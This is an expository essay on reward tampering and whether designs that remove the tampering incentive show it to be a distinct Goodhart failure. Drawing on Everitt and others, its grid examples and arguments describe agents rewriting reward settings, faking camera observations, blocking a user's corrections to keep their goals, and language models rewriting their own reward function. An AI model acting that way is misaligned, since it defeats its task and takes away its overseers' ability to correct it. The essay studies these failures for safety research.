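# Agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward, and whether they show that tampering is a distinct kind of Goodhart failure

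## Reward tampering, Goodhart's law and the argument to be tested

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers choose the reward to represent a task, such as driving to an address or clearing a floor. An agent that can alter the program that computes the reward, or the program's inputs, may be able to get a high reward without doing the task.

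Researchers have proposed several agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward but leave the reward function as flawed as before. Other failures that come from optimizing a measure, described by Goodhart's law, seem to require a better measure or less optimization. If tampering can be prevented in another way, perhaps it is a different kind of failure.

### Intended and observed reward

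The usual mathematical model divides time into steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent receives a reward $R_t$ for that state and takes an action $A_t$, and the world moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the episode. The model relies on the assumption that an agent that collects the most reward has also done the task.

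Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, question that assumption and distinguish two reward functions. The intended reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, is what the designer's ideal function would give. The observed reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, is what the agent receives from the function that is running, typically as a program on a nearby computer. Here $\Theta$ stands for the function's settings. The running function's settings have a time index because the user can update them, or the agent can interfere with them, between steps.

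Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles hold the settings, and stepping on one flips its setting between +1 and −1. An agent that maximizes observed reward does best by getting both settings to +1 and then moving all the diamonds and rocks into the goal area. This policy earns it the most observed reward even if it knows that the user wants only diamonds.

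### Tampering and gaming

Changing the settings is an instance of reward-function tampering. In Everitt and colleagues' definition, the user assumes that certain conditions will hold (nobody edits the source code, the agent doesn't dodge corrections) and that the running reward function will then match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. For example, a salesman might get into the payroll system and rewrite the formula for his own bonus. Similarly, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, which in principle is enough to set the score directly.

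Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train them on human judgments. This makes feedback tampering possible, in which an agent tampers with the reward function by influencing the people or data it is learned from. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, imagine a traffic system that should satisfy its users' preferences about where to go. It can score well by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. More generally, they argue that any task specification has to exist physically somewhere, as code on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, so an agent acting in the same world may be able to tamper with it.

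Input tampering feeds the reward function false information without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The formal definition again depends on what the designer intended. A reward function relies on some relationship between the features of the world that matter and the observations it receives. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, since a robot has to be able to turn its head, but input tampering pushes the relationship outside the range the designer intended.

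Finally, gaming is scoring well on a badly specified reward function without altering it. Krakovna and colleagues give the examples of a student who copies homework and an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The agent's designers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of racing. Nothing had interfered with the scoring, which poorly specified what the designers wanted.

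The line between gaming and tampering is less clear than these examples make it look. Everitt and colleagues state early on that reward tampering excludes gaming, which is hard to reconcile with their later description of input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming" in which false input misleads the function. The homework case is also hard to classify, because copied answers break the link between what the student knows and what the teacher sees, which makes copying look like input tampering too. The simplest fix is to use "gaming" only for cases in which both the function and its information are intact.

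Nothing in the grid itself marks two of its tiles as a reward function. Someone still has to designate them as one, and decide which ways of influencing them are legitimate, before "tampering" means anything. Everitt and colleagues make this point about their own definition. What counts as "inappropriate" influence therefore depends on the designer's intentions, and so does any claim that tampering is a category of its own.

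Usage in the literature varies as well. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) counts gaming and tampering as two types of "reward hacking". *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting loopholes and "tampering" for manipulating the rewarding process. Many people also say "wireheading", a word from experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains and forgot to eat. It sometimes covers only reward-function tampering and sometimes input tampering too.

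In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a later experiment, in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In under one percent of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. The training series was artificial, but the result is a reason not to assume that gaming and tampering are unrelated, even though they are defined separately.

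### Instrumental goals and how to rule them out

Whether an agent tampers depends on what it can do and what it would gain. Everitt and colleagues combine these conditions by saying that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Flipping the settings in the grid meets both conditions.

They use causal influence diagrams to find or exclude such goals. In these graphs, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it optimizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow runs from a cause to something it may affect. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

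Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work through a familiar case. A recommender system chooses posts for a user, and its objective is clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks. So the diagram contains the path

posts → user's opinions → clicks,

and the system may have something to gain from changing what the user thinks. It may, for instance, be easier to predict what an agitated person will click on.

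The formal test for an incentive to control a variable $X$ is whether the agent's expected utility could change if it chose its effect on $X$ separately from all its other effects. Let $U$ be the agent's utility, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it has under decision $d$ and everything else went on as before. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some $d$ for which the expected values of $U_{X_d}$ and $U$ differ. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to the objective. The path is necessary because without it either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the objective. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$, so the agent has no incentive to control $X$.

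This suggests repairing the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The user's changed opinions then no longer affect the objective, but the system still has an incentive to pick posts the user would like. The repair works only if the prediction is about the original user and excludes the effect of posts the user has already read. One way to ensure this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

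A diagram can rule incentives out in this way but can't prove them present. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another, whereas a missing arrow means that it does not, whatever the numbers. When a diagram *allows* an incentive under the theorem, some system with those arrows has it, but the designer's system may not. For example, if a program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the program's settings, even though the diagram still contains the path from the agent's action through those settings to the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore write that a diagram can "only be used to assert the absence of instrumental goals".

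A causal graph can show that an agent has no incentive to do something, but this finding is reliable only if the arrows are correct, which requires knowing the causal structure. The graph also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. And an agent may cause an effect it has no incentive to cause. For example, a recommender with nothing to gain from changing users' opinions may still change them as a side effect of the posts it serves.

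Another rule for reading the diagrams becomes important when an agent learns its reward function from people. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the variable affects the reward only because the agent will act on it, so the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. The agent could do this by asking a user a clearer question, but also by interrogating the user by force.

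### Goodhart's law in four parts

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start using it for control. The law named after him now covers almost any case in which people optimize a measure and lose what it was measuring. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to classify these cases in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They start from a goal $G$ and a proxy $M$, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world. The decision-maker cannot see $G$ and so selects states in which $M$ is high. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization breaks the statistical relationship between $G$ and $M$. The paper explains four mechanisms by which this can happen, which Garrabrant had proposed earlier.

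Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. For example, if the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. Similarly, the student who comes top in a single exam is probably both good and lucky that day. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but the score overstates what one gets. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure.

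In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the world into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so anyone using it to predict damage will underestimate the damage from the strongest storms. The relationship can fail because it was a formula that is a good approximation only over a narrow range, or because the underlying process is different under extreme conditions.

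Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the measure. A teacher who raises the marks in the register raises the measure of learning without producing any learning. Unlike the mechanisms above, this one doesn't require anyone to be ignorant. The teacher understands exactly how marks relate to learning, but changing the marks destroys that relationship.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the breeders are manipulating the metric, so an adversary here brings about a causal Goodhart effect, and their four mechanisms overlap. The teacher at the register is much like an agent rewriting its own reward function, which is one reason Krakovna and Kumar (2019) classify tampering as causal Goodhart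 in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### The removability argument

One defence against tampering is to isolate or encrypt the reward program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect such protections to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. The designs discussed here change the agent's incentives instead. Some have the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function, some define its reward in terms of its learned model of the world, and others train it on feedback about an action other than the one it took. One can argue as follows from the success of such designs.

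1. Some designs leave the agent with no incentive to tamper, however capable it is.
2. They do so without improving the proxy. The reward function remains as badly specified as before.
3. No comparable change of design removes the other Goodhart effects.
4. A failure that designers can remove separately is a category of its own.

It would follow that reward tampering is a separate category from Garrabrant's four. This four-premise form is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, and the writers who come closest to parts of it mostly had other aims.

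The opening premise has the clearest source, which is Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes people trying to stop a reward-maximizing system from interfering with its reward by punishing each trick as they think of it. They can't list all the tricks beforehand, and the system keeps getting smarter while the punishments stay the same. So they add "patch after patch after patch", until a change of perspective makes the patches unnecessary. The agent now assesses plans with its present utility function instead of trying to predict what that function would output. But Demski adds in parentheses that people then end up making entirely new patches on a higher level, about more important things. The change removes what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem remains, which is to define how much a human likes a plan in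 a way the agent can't manipulate.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call their designs "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability" with respect to tampering. A safeguard that blocks tampering works only if its designer outsmarts the agent, whereas a missing path in the diagram means that no policy can gain anything through the variable in question. The claim depends on the assumptions that keep the path missing, for instance that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which turns one of these designs into a practical training method, accordingly credits the earlier work with giving conditions under which the incentive disappears. The theorem holds however capable the agent is, but its guarantee does not extend to a real machine for which one of the assumptions fails.

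The premise about the proxy also comes from the same authors, who write that their designs "still leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function". They meant this as a limitation, but in the removability argument it serves as evidence. A design that worked by improving the reward function would be one more case of fixing a bad measure, and would not suggest that tampering is distinct. The premise seems easy to accept when a design changes only how the agent consults its existing reward function, but it is less obvious when a design changes the function's input, because it is then unclear whether the proxy is still the same.

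The published precursors contain no fully general argument for the third premise, but it has partial support. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that regressional effects are unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed formally that designers cannot prevent reward hacking, in the sense of exploiting a misspecified objective, unless they restrict the set of policies open to the agent or control the optimization. But restricting the policies is itself a change of design, so the premise depends heavily on what "comparable" means. The premise is also a universal negative, so a single design that removed, say, extremal effects without changing the proxy would refute it.

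The last premise differs from the others because it is a principle about how to classify failures, which no theorem or experiment could establish. Africa and Ting (2026) come closest to asserting it in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They distinguish wireheading, or manipulating the measurement process, from the reward hacking that people observe today, and say the distinction matters because the solutions "differ fundamentally". In their view, reward hacking needs better-specified rewards, whereas wireheading needs architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals. This is very nearly an argument that failures with different remedies are different in kind, but just before it they call wireheading a subset of reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues do much the same in *Specification gaming*, which treats avoiding reward tampering both as a separate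 part of designing an aligned agent and as one of three challenges in overcoming specification gaming.

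## Scoring the future with the present reward function

The simplest of the designs changes one index in the quantity that an agent maximizes. Suppose that the agent decides at step $k$ and the episode ends at step $m$. A standard reinforcement learner chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

so the settings that the reward program has at step $t$ determine the reward at step $t$. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose an agent that maximizes the expected value of a slightly different sum:

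$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The current-reward-function agent scores every future state it imagines using the reward program's settings at the moment of decision, $\Theta_k$. If a plan begins by rewriting the reward program, the standard agent values the plan by the rewards the rewritten program would give. The current-reward-function agent instead predicts which states the plan would lead to and scores them with the existing program. Its score would be higher if $\Theta_k$ gave higher rewards, but $\Theta_k$ is already set when the agent acts, so no action can change it. At the next step the agent decides again, using whatever settings the program has by then.

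### From Gödel machines to query access

The idea seems to go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a machine that can rewrite all of its own software. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that contains an ordinary problem solver and a searcher that looks for proofs. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and its utility function $u$, which measures its expected future success. It may replace any part of itself, including the searcher, but only after it has proved that

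$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is}).$$

Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that waiting would not score higher. The comparison uses the present $u$ on both sides, which is what matters for tampering. If a rewrite replaces $u$ with a function that returns a million for everything, the million adds nothing to the rewrite's score, because the comparison doesn't use the new function.

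Schmidhuber's typical utility function $u$ is the expected sum of reward inputs over the rest of the machine's life. Such a machine has no reason to edit $u$, but it may well have a reason to interfere with the device that sends the rewards, since extra reward also raises the sum under the present $u$. Scoring the future with the present function protects only that function. If it just adds up incoming rewards, a reward program running elsewhere is as exposed to tampering as before.

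Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore give the agent query access to the reward function, so it can look up the reward for any state without visiting it. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the designer would give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the settings. This should often be feasible, since the reward function is usually a computer program. The program must accept the agent's own representation of the world as input, which designers can arrange by training the function on that representation. The agent may also learn faster, because it only has to learn how the world works, not what the designer rewards.

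Many agents that plan with a model of the world look similar but lack this protection, because they learn to predict their rewards from the rewards they have received. If such an agent crosses the settings tiles a few times, a good predictive model will learn to predict the resulting jump in reward, and the agent will then prefer plans that lead there. An agent that scores plans with the existing reward program doesn't develop this preference, because that program's output depends only on diamonds and rocks.

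### Using a function and mentioning it

In 2011 Daniel Dewey described agents of this type as observation-utility maximizers. They apply a utility function to their history of actions and observations, rather than maximizing a reward that arrives from outside. Demski explains the difference using the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the name to talk about a city, whereas "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself. According to Demski, a standard reinforcement learner maximizes "the function in the utility module", a description that fits whatever function is there, including one the agent has just installed. An observation-utility agent uses the function that the module contains now, so swapping in another one doesn't raise its score.

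On this reading, the easy problem of wireheading is easy because the designer already has a function to give the agent. Scoring the future with that function becomes less reliable if the agent can't compute what it would return. Demski imagines an AI that must do what an ideal society would decide after long reflection. Nobody can simulate that society, so the AI has to reason about what the society would decide. If the imagined society would contain a copy of the AI, the AI's own choices could affect the decision, and it would again have a reason to make its goal easy to satisfy.

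Scoring everything with the present function can also remove an agent's reason to learn more about its goal. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must bring someone a sandwich without knowing whether the person is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out the location subtracts 0.1. A utility function that is half "go home" and half "go to work" gives 0.5 for either destination, even after the drone learns where the person is. Finding out first therefore scores only 0.4, so the drone delivers without checking.

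Dewey's value learner instead scores each imagined future with the mixture of utility functions it would hold after the observations in that future, which makes finding out worth 0.9. A rule specified in advance determines which observations count as evidence for which function, so the agent can't tamper by simply adopting the function that is easiest to satisfy. The rule is less reassuring if the evidence comes from people the agent can influence.

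### A worked example

To illustrate the difference, suppose that five rewards remain in the grid, and that one diamond and two rocks lie so close to the goal area that the agent can deliver any of them before the next reward. Changing a setting uses up one of the five rewards, because the goal area is still empty when that reward arrives. The intended settings are again +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

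| Present settings | Plan | Score given by a standard agent | Score given by a current-reward-function agent | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds +1, rocks −1 (correct) | Deliver the diamond | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diamonds +1, rocks −1 (correct) | Make rocks pay, deliver everything | 12 | −4 | −4 |
| Diamonds −1, rocks +1 (wrong) | Deliver both rocks | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Diamonds −1, rocks +1 (wrong) | Make diamonds pay, deliver everything | 12 | 4 | −4 |

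With the correct settings, delivering the diamond earns 1 on each of five occasions, for a total of 5. If the agent first changes the settings so that rocks earn reward, it can collect 3 on each of the remaining four occasions, for a total of 12, so the standard agent tampers. The current-reward-function agent scores the same outcome, one diamond and two rocks on each of four occasions, using the correct settings. Each rock then counts as −1, so the total is 4 × (1 − 2) = −4, and the agent delivers the diamond instead.

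Suppose the designer made a mistake and the program rewards the agent for delivering rocks. The standard agent still tampers, since that earns 12 rather than 10. The current-reward-function agent leaves the settings alone and delivers both rocks. Its design removes the tampering but not the wrong objective, which is the main evidence for the removability argument's claim that these designs work without improving the proxy. In this case the user would have been better off with the tampering agent, whose plan is worth −4 by the intended settings, compared with −10 for the agent that carries out the mistaken instruction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent's refusal to rewrite its goals is little comfort if those goals were bad to begin with.

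In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Goodhart's law, a designer who makes the agent score the future with its present reward function has replaced the proxy. A proxy in their account assigns a number to every state of the world, and that state includes the tiles that hold the settings. The standard agent's proxy, $R(S;\Theta)$, depends on those tiles. The current-reward-function agent's proxy, $R(S;\Theta_k)$, ignores any later change to them. The two proxies agree wherever the settings are unchanged and can disagree wherever someone has altered them. To replace the proxy, the designer had to know which tiles hold the settings.

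Whether the design changes the proxy therefore depends on what counts as the proxy. The design keeps the same rule for valuing diamonds and rocks, so the proxy is unchanged if it is only that rule. If the proxy includes everything that determines the agent's score, the design does change it, in exactly the places where tampering would have raised the score. The narrower definition seems closer to what people mean by a badly specified reward. But someone who prefers the wider one could fairly describe the design as a repair to the proxy, and then its success would be little evidence about whether tampering is a distinct kind of Goodhart failure.

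### What the agent assumes about its later decisions

A current-reward-function agent scores the future with its present reward function, but it also has to predict what it will do in that future. If its reward function is going to change, its later decisions will serve the new function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that the agent's behavior depends heavily on whether it takes this into account.

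In their model every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility one step further away counts for less by a factor $\gamma$. They compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
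- An ignorant agent scores every step with its present function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also scores every step with its present function, but predicts that its later actions will follow whatever policy or function it has by then.

The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by installing a function that returns 1 for everything. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that total is 10. Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to rewrite its own utility function. After that, its chess moves no longer affect its utility, and it only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

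The ignorant agent gains nothing from the same command. A new utility function affects neither how it scores the future nor which actions it predicts, so its expected utility is the same with or without the modification. But it also has no reason to avoid the command, so it may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent avoids the command because a successor that gets full utility from any move would have no reason to play well. It would win fewer games, so the plan scores lower under the present function. The general proof works by induction. Suppose the agent's policy is optimal so far and it considers a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a positive probability, so this mistake lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. Keeping the present policy would have been strictly better, which contradicts the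 assumption that the agent chooses optimally.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that such an agent will not modify itself, and Hibbard notes that this result agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about Gödel machines. But Hibbard's agent modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop this condition and let the agent break ties arbitrarily. Their agent may change its code, for instance to run faster, but every policy it adopts acts optimally by its original utility function. This guarantee covers only the histories that the agent actually produces, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations it will never reach.

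Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the same distinction for reward functions. Their terms refer to time-inconsistency (TI), as when an agent brings rocks to the goal area and then carries them out again after its settings change. A TI-considering agent plans for the change, like the realistic agent, whereas a TI-ignoring agent, like the ignorant agent, plans as if all its later decisions would serve the present function. A TI-ignoring agent could have an accurate model of how its own code may change and still be designed to disregard this when it scores plans.

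The TI-considering agent plans by backwards induction. It works out what it would do at the last step for every possible state and setting, then uses those answers to work out the step before, and so on back to the present. The TI-ignoring agent's planning is simpler because it compares complete plans under one fixed reward function and doesn't need to predict the settings.

### Resisting correction and ignoring accidents

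The difference matters most when the reward function is wrong and the user tries to fix it. Suppose that, in the earlier grid with the wrong settings, the user will correct both settings after the second reward. The agent can deliver the two rocks now, or it can block the user first, which means giving up one reward.

A TI-considering agent predicts that if it doesn't block the correction, its later self will remove the rocks and bring in the diamond. Under its present reward function, that future is worth 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. Blocking the user and then keeping the rocks in place for four rewards is worth 8, so it blocks the user. A TI-ignoring agent assumes that the rocks will stay, so it values delivering them immediately at 10. It would give up one reward by blocking the user first, so it doesn't. The correction goes through, and the intended reward is −1 instead of −8.

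In the causal diagram, the TI-considering agent's incentive appears as the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1,$$

where $R_3^1$ is the reward for the state at step 3 by the settings of step 1. The path runs through the agent's own later action. Ordinarily that would mean that the agent could only want the variable to be more informative. But the decision at step 2 may serve a different reward function, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw it as though it belonged to another agent. The present agent then has a reason to control what its successor pursues.

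People can also have a reason to preserve their current goals. In the discussion under *Value learners & wireheading*, someone imagines a hedonist who only ever cares about the next three years. The hedonist takes out a loan due after that, planning to enjoy the money without worrying about repayment. But two years later, the repayment will fall within the next three years, and the hedonist will start to worry. The plan would work better if the hedonist could stop the later self from caring. Similarly, an agent that looks only $N$ steps ahead may benefit from modifying itself to look $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step. Neither case involves a reward program, so the incentive to preserve goals seems to arise whenever an agent foresees that its standards will change.

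Everitt, Filan and colleagues list other changes that a realistic agent would resist. If its designers meant its initial utility function to change as it learned about human values, it would have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. If they made it occasionally try unfamiliar actions to discover mistakes in its model of the world, it might remove that feature too, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

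A TI-ignoring agent does none of this, but it doesn't protect anything either. It would walk across the settings tiles if they lay on the shortest route, even though the flipped settings would reverse what it did next. It also wouldn't repair a broken connection through which the user sends corrections. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call such an agent weakly corrigible, meaning it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also maintain the user's ability to make updates and avoid changes to the world that the user might later object to and be unable to reverse.

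They give the example of an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the agent's reward function when that number is reached. It starts the process anyway, because its present reward function rewards diamonds. Accepting the correction doesn't help, since by then neither the agent nor the user can stop production. A designer could add penalties for such actions, but that requires a better reward function.

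A designer could build an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function but takes into account future changes to its beliefs. The agent would then protect its knowledge of the world from damage without resisting a user who wants to correct its reward function.

### Interruptions, SARSA and Q-learning

A learning agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if it doesn't learn to avoid or seek out being stopped or overridden by a human operator. Drawing on Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on this problem, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, may naturally fall on opposite sides of the TI distinction.

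Both algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a new target:

$$\text{SARSA: } r+\gamma Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a).$$

In SARSA, $a'$ is the next action the agent actually takes. If an operator often stops a robot in one corridor, the low value of stopping lowers the estimates for the corridor, and the robot learns to go another way. Q-learning instead uses the best action available in $s'$, whether or not the agent gets to take it. Its estimate for the corridor reflects what the robot could have achieved without the operator, so the interruptions give the robot no reason to avoid the corridor.

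The parallel only concerns how the algorithms treat later decisions. Standard Q-learning still learns from the reward it receives, so in the grid it could learn that stepping on the settings tiles increases its reward. To get a TI-ignoring current-reward-function agent, the designer would also have to recompute past rewards with the present settings. In practice, an agent that learns a good model of its own behaviour may also come to plan with the TI-considering view of the future, even if the designer intended otherwise, because that view is the accurate one.

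### Three assumptions

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future reward function. Their conclusion depends on three assumptions, each of which rules out one way the function's future settings could affect the present agent's score.

The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can read the function. In open-source game theory, which studies programs that can inspect each other's code before they interact, an agent may need to change its goals to make a good contract. Suppose a trader in the grid will give three diamonds only to an agent whose program doesn't reward rocks. An agent whose present function rewards both rocks and diamonds would then have a reason to switch off the reward for rocks, because the extra diamonds would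 raise its score under the present function.

The function must also be uninformative about the world. For example, the user might know that the floor of the goal area is about to collapse on one side, and change the settings in a way that reveals which side. The agent could use this information to decide where to put its diamonds, whether or not it adopts the new settings as its goal. So even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to bring about the update, or to make it reveal more.

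Finally, rewards have to be state-based, meaning they depend on things like the positions of the rocks and diamonds and not on the reward function itself. Penalizing the agent for every change to its reward function would break this assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention such penalties as an easy way to prevent dangerous self-modification, but choose not to rely on them. Some modifications are useful, and it may be hard to write a rule that allows only those. A penalty for any change would also give a TI-ignoring agent a reason to stop the user from correcting it. A penalty for stepping on a settings tile would still be state-based, because it depends on the agent's position in the grid.

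The result for TI-ignoring agents depends on all three assumptions. Without them, a standard agent may still have an incentive to tamper, and a TI-considering agent can still have an incentive to preserve its reward function. But if any of the assumptions fails, a TI-considering agent may also have an incentive to change its reward function, and this can outweigh the incentive to preserve it.

In the earlier model of self-modification, Everitt, Filan and colleagues assume that neither the utility functions nor the agent's predictions about its observations depend on past modifications. These assumptions roughly correspond to the state-based and private conditions. The agent in this model chooses its own next utility function, so it learns nothing from seeing which one it gets. The case is harder when a user updates the reward function from outside. None of these conditions stops an agent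 from feeding false information to a function that it leaves intact. The realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

### Whether preserving a reward function counts as tampering

A TI-considering agent no longer has an incentive to make its reward function more generous, but it now has one to keep the function as it is. This is arguably enough, since the agent no longer has a shortcut around its task, and designers would often welcome an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and intruders. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. If so, preservation is a general feature of pursuing goals rather than a remnant of reward tampering.

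An agent that gives up a reward to block the user's corrections is still tampering, because the definition of tampering covers dodging those corrections. It has exchanged one form of reward-function tampering for another, so TI-considering agents don't support the claim that some designs leave no incentive to tamper.

They also fit badly with the idea that tampering is separate from having a bad proxy. An agent that guards the present settings does no harm if those settings are correct and nobody has a good reason to change them. If the settings are wrong, guarding them does harm, which grows with the size of the mistake. A better reward function therefore remedies the harm from tampering by a TI-considering agent. Under the removability argument, it should remedy the other Goodhart effects but not tampering.

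The argument has to rest on TI-ignoring agents. Under the three assumptions, they have no incentive to corrupt or defend their reward function, so the incentive to tamper is removed in a fairly strict sense. But they are also indifferent to whether they keep this design. In Everitt, Filan and colleagues' model, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to every modification of its future policy, including one that would turn it into a realistic agent. The designer therefore still has to keep the agent indifferent.

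## Defining reward on the agent's model of the world

An agent that evaluates possible futures with its current reward function can still gain by giving that function false information. Reward functions usually work from camera images or other sensor readings rather than directly from the state of the world, and the agent can often influence those readings.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their grid. The agent's camera covers only the four tiles to its upper right, and the reward function counts the diamonds that the latest image shows in the goal area. Whenever the agent steps on a particular tile, a fake diamond appears in one part of the image, as if the agent had taped a small picture to the lens. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most observed reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

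A current-reward-function agent would choose the same plan. In the earlier grid it could look up the reward for any arrangement of rocks and diamonds, so a fake image made no difference. Here the function accepts only images, and the present function returns four for an image of four diamonds, whatever is in front of the lens. In the causal diagram, the incentive appears as the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2,$$

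where $O_2$ is the observation at step 2 and $\Theta^{O}_2$ describes how observations relate to the world at that step. The path doesn't pass through the reward function's settings, so it stays open when the agent uses the present settings for everything.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced an abstract version of the taped lens called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step the environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into the observation that the agent receives:

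$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent writes the program $d_t$ as part of its action, so it completely controls what it observes. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

A reinforcement learner will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it assigns this a probability $p$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if it doesn't use the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the box it can set its reward to 1, so using it is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

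$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If it earns 0.5 on average by doing its task, it needs to be about two-thirds sure.

An agent that wants to reach a goal quickly may need much less confidence. Ring and Orseau define such a goal by what the agent observes, and halve its value with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten actions but three observations are enough to satisfy the definition, the agent will fake the observations once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, because it can fill its input with something predictable. Few designers want an agent that seeks only knowledge, but it is the only one that avoids using the box constantly, since it can't learn much about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

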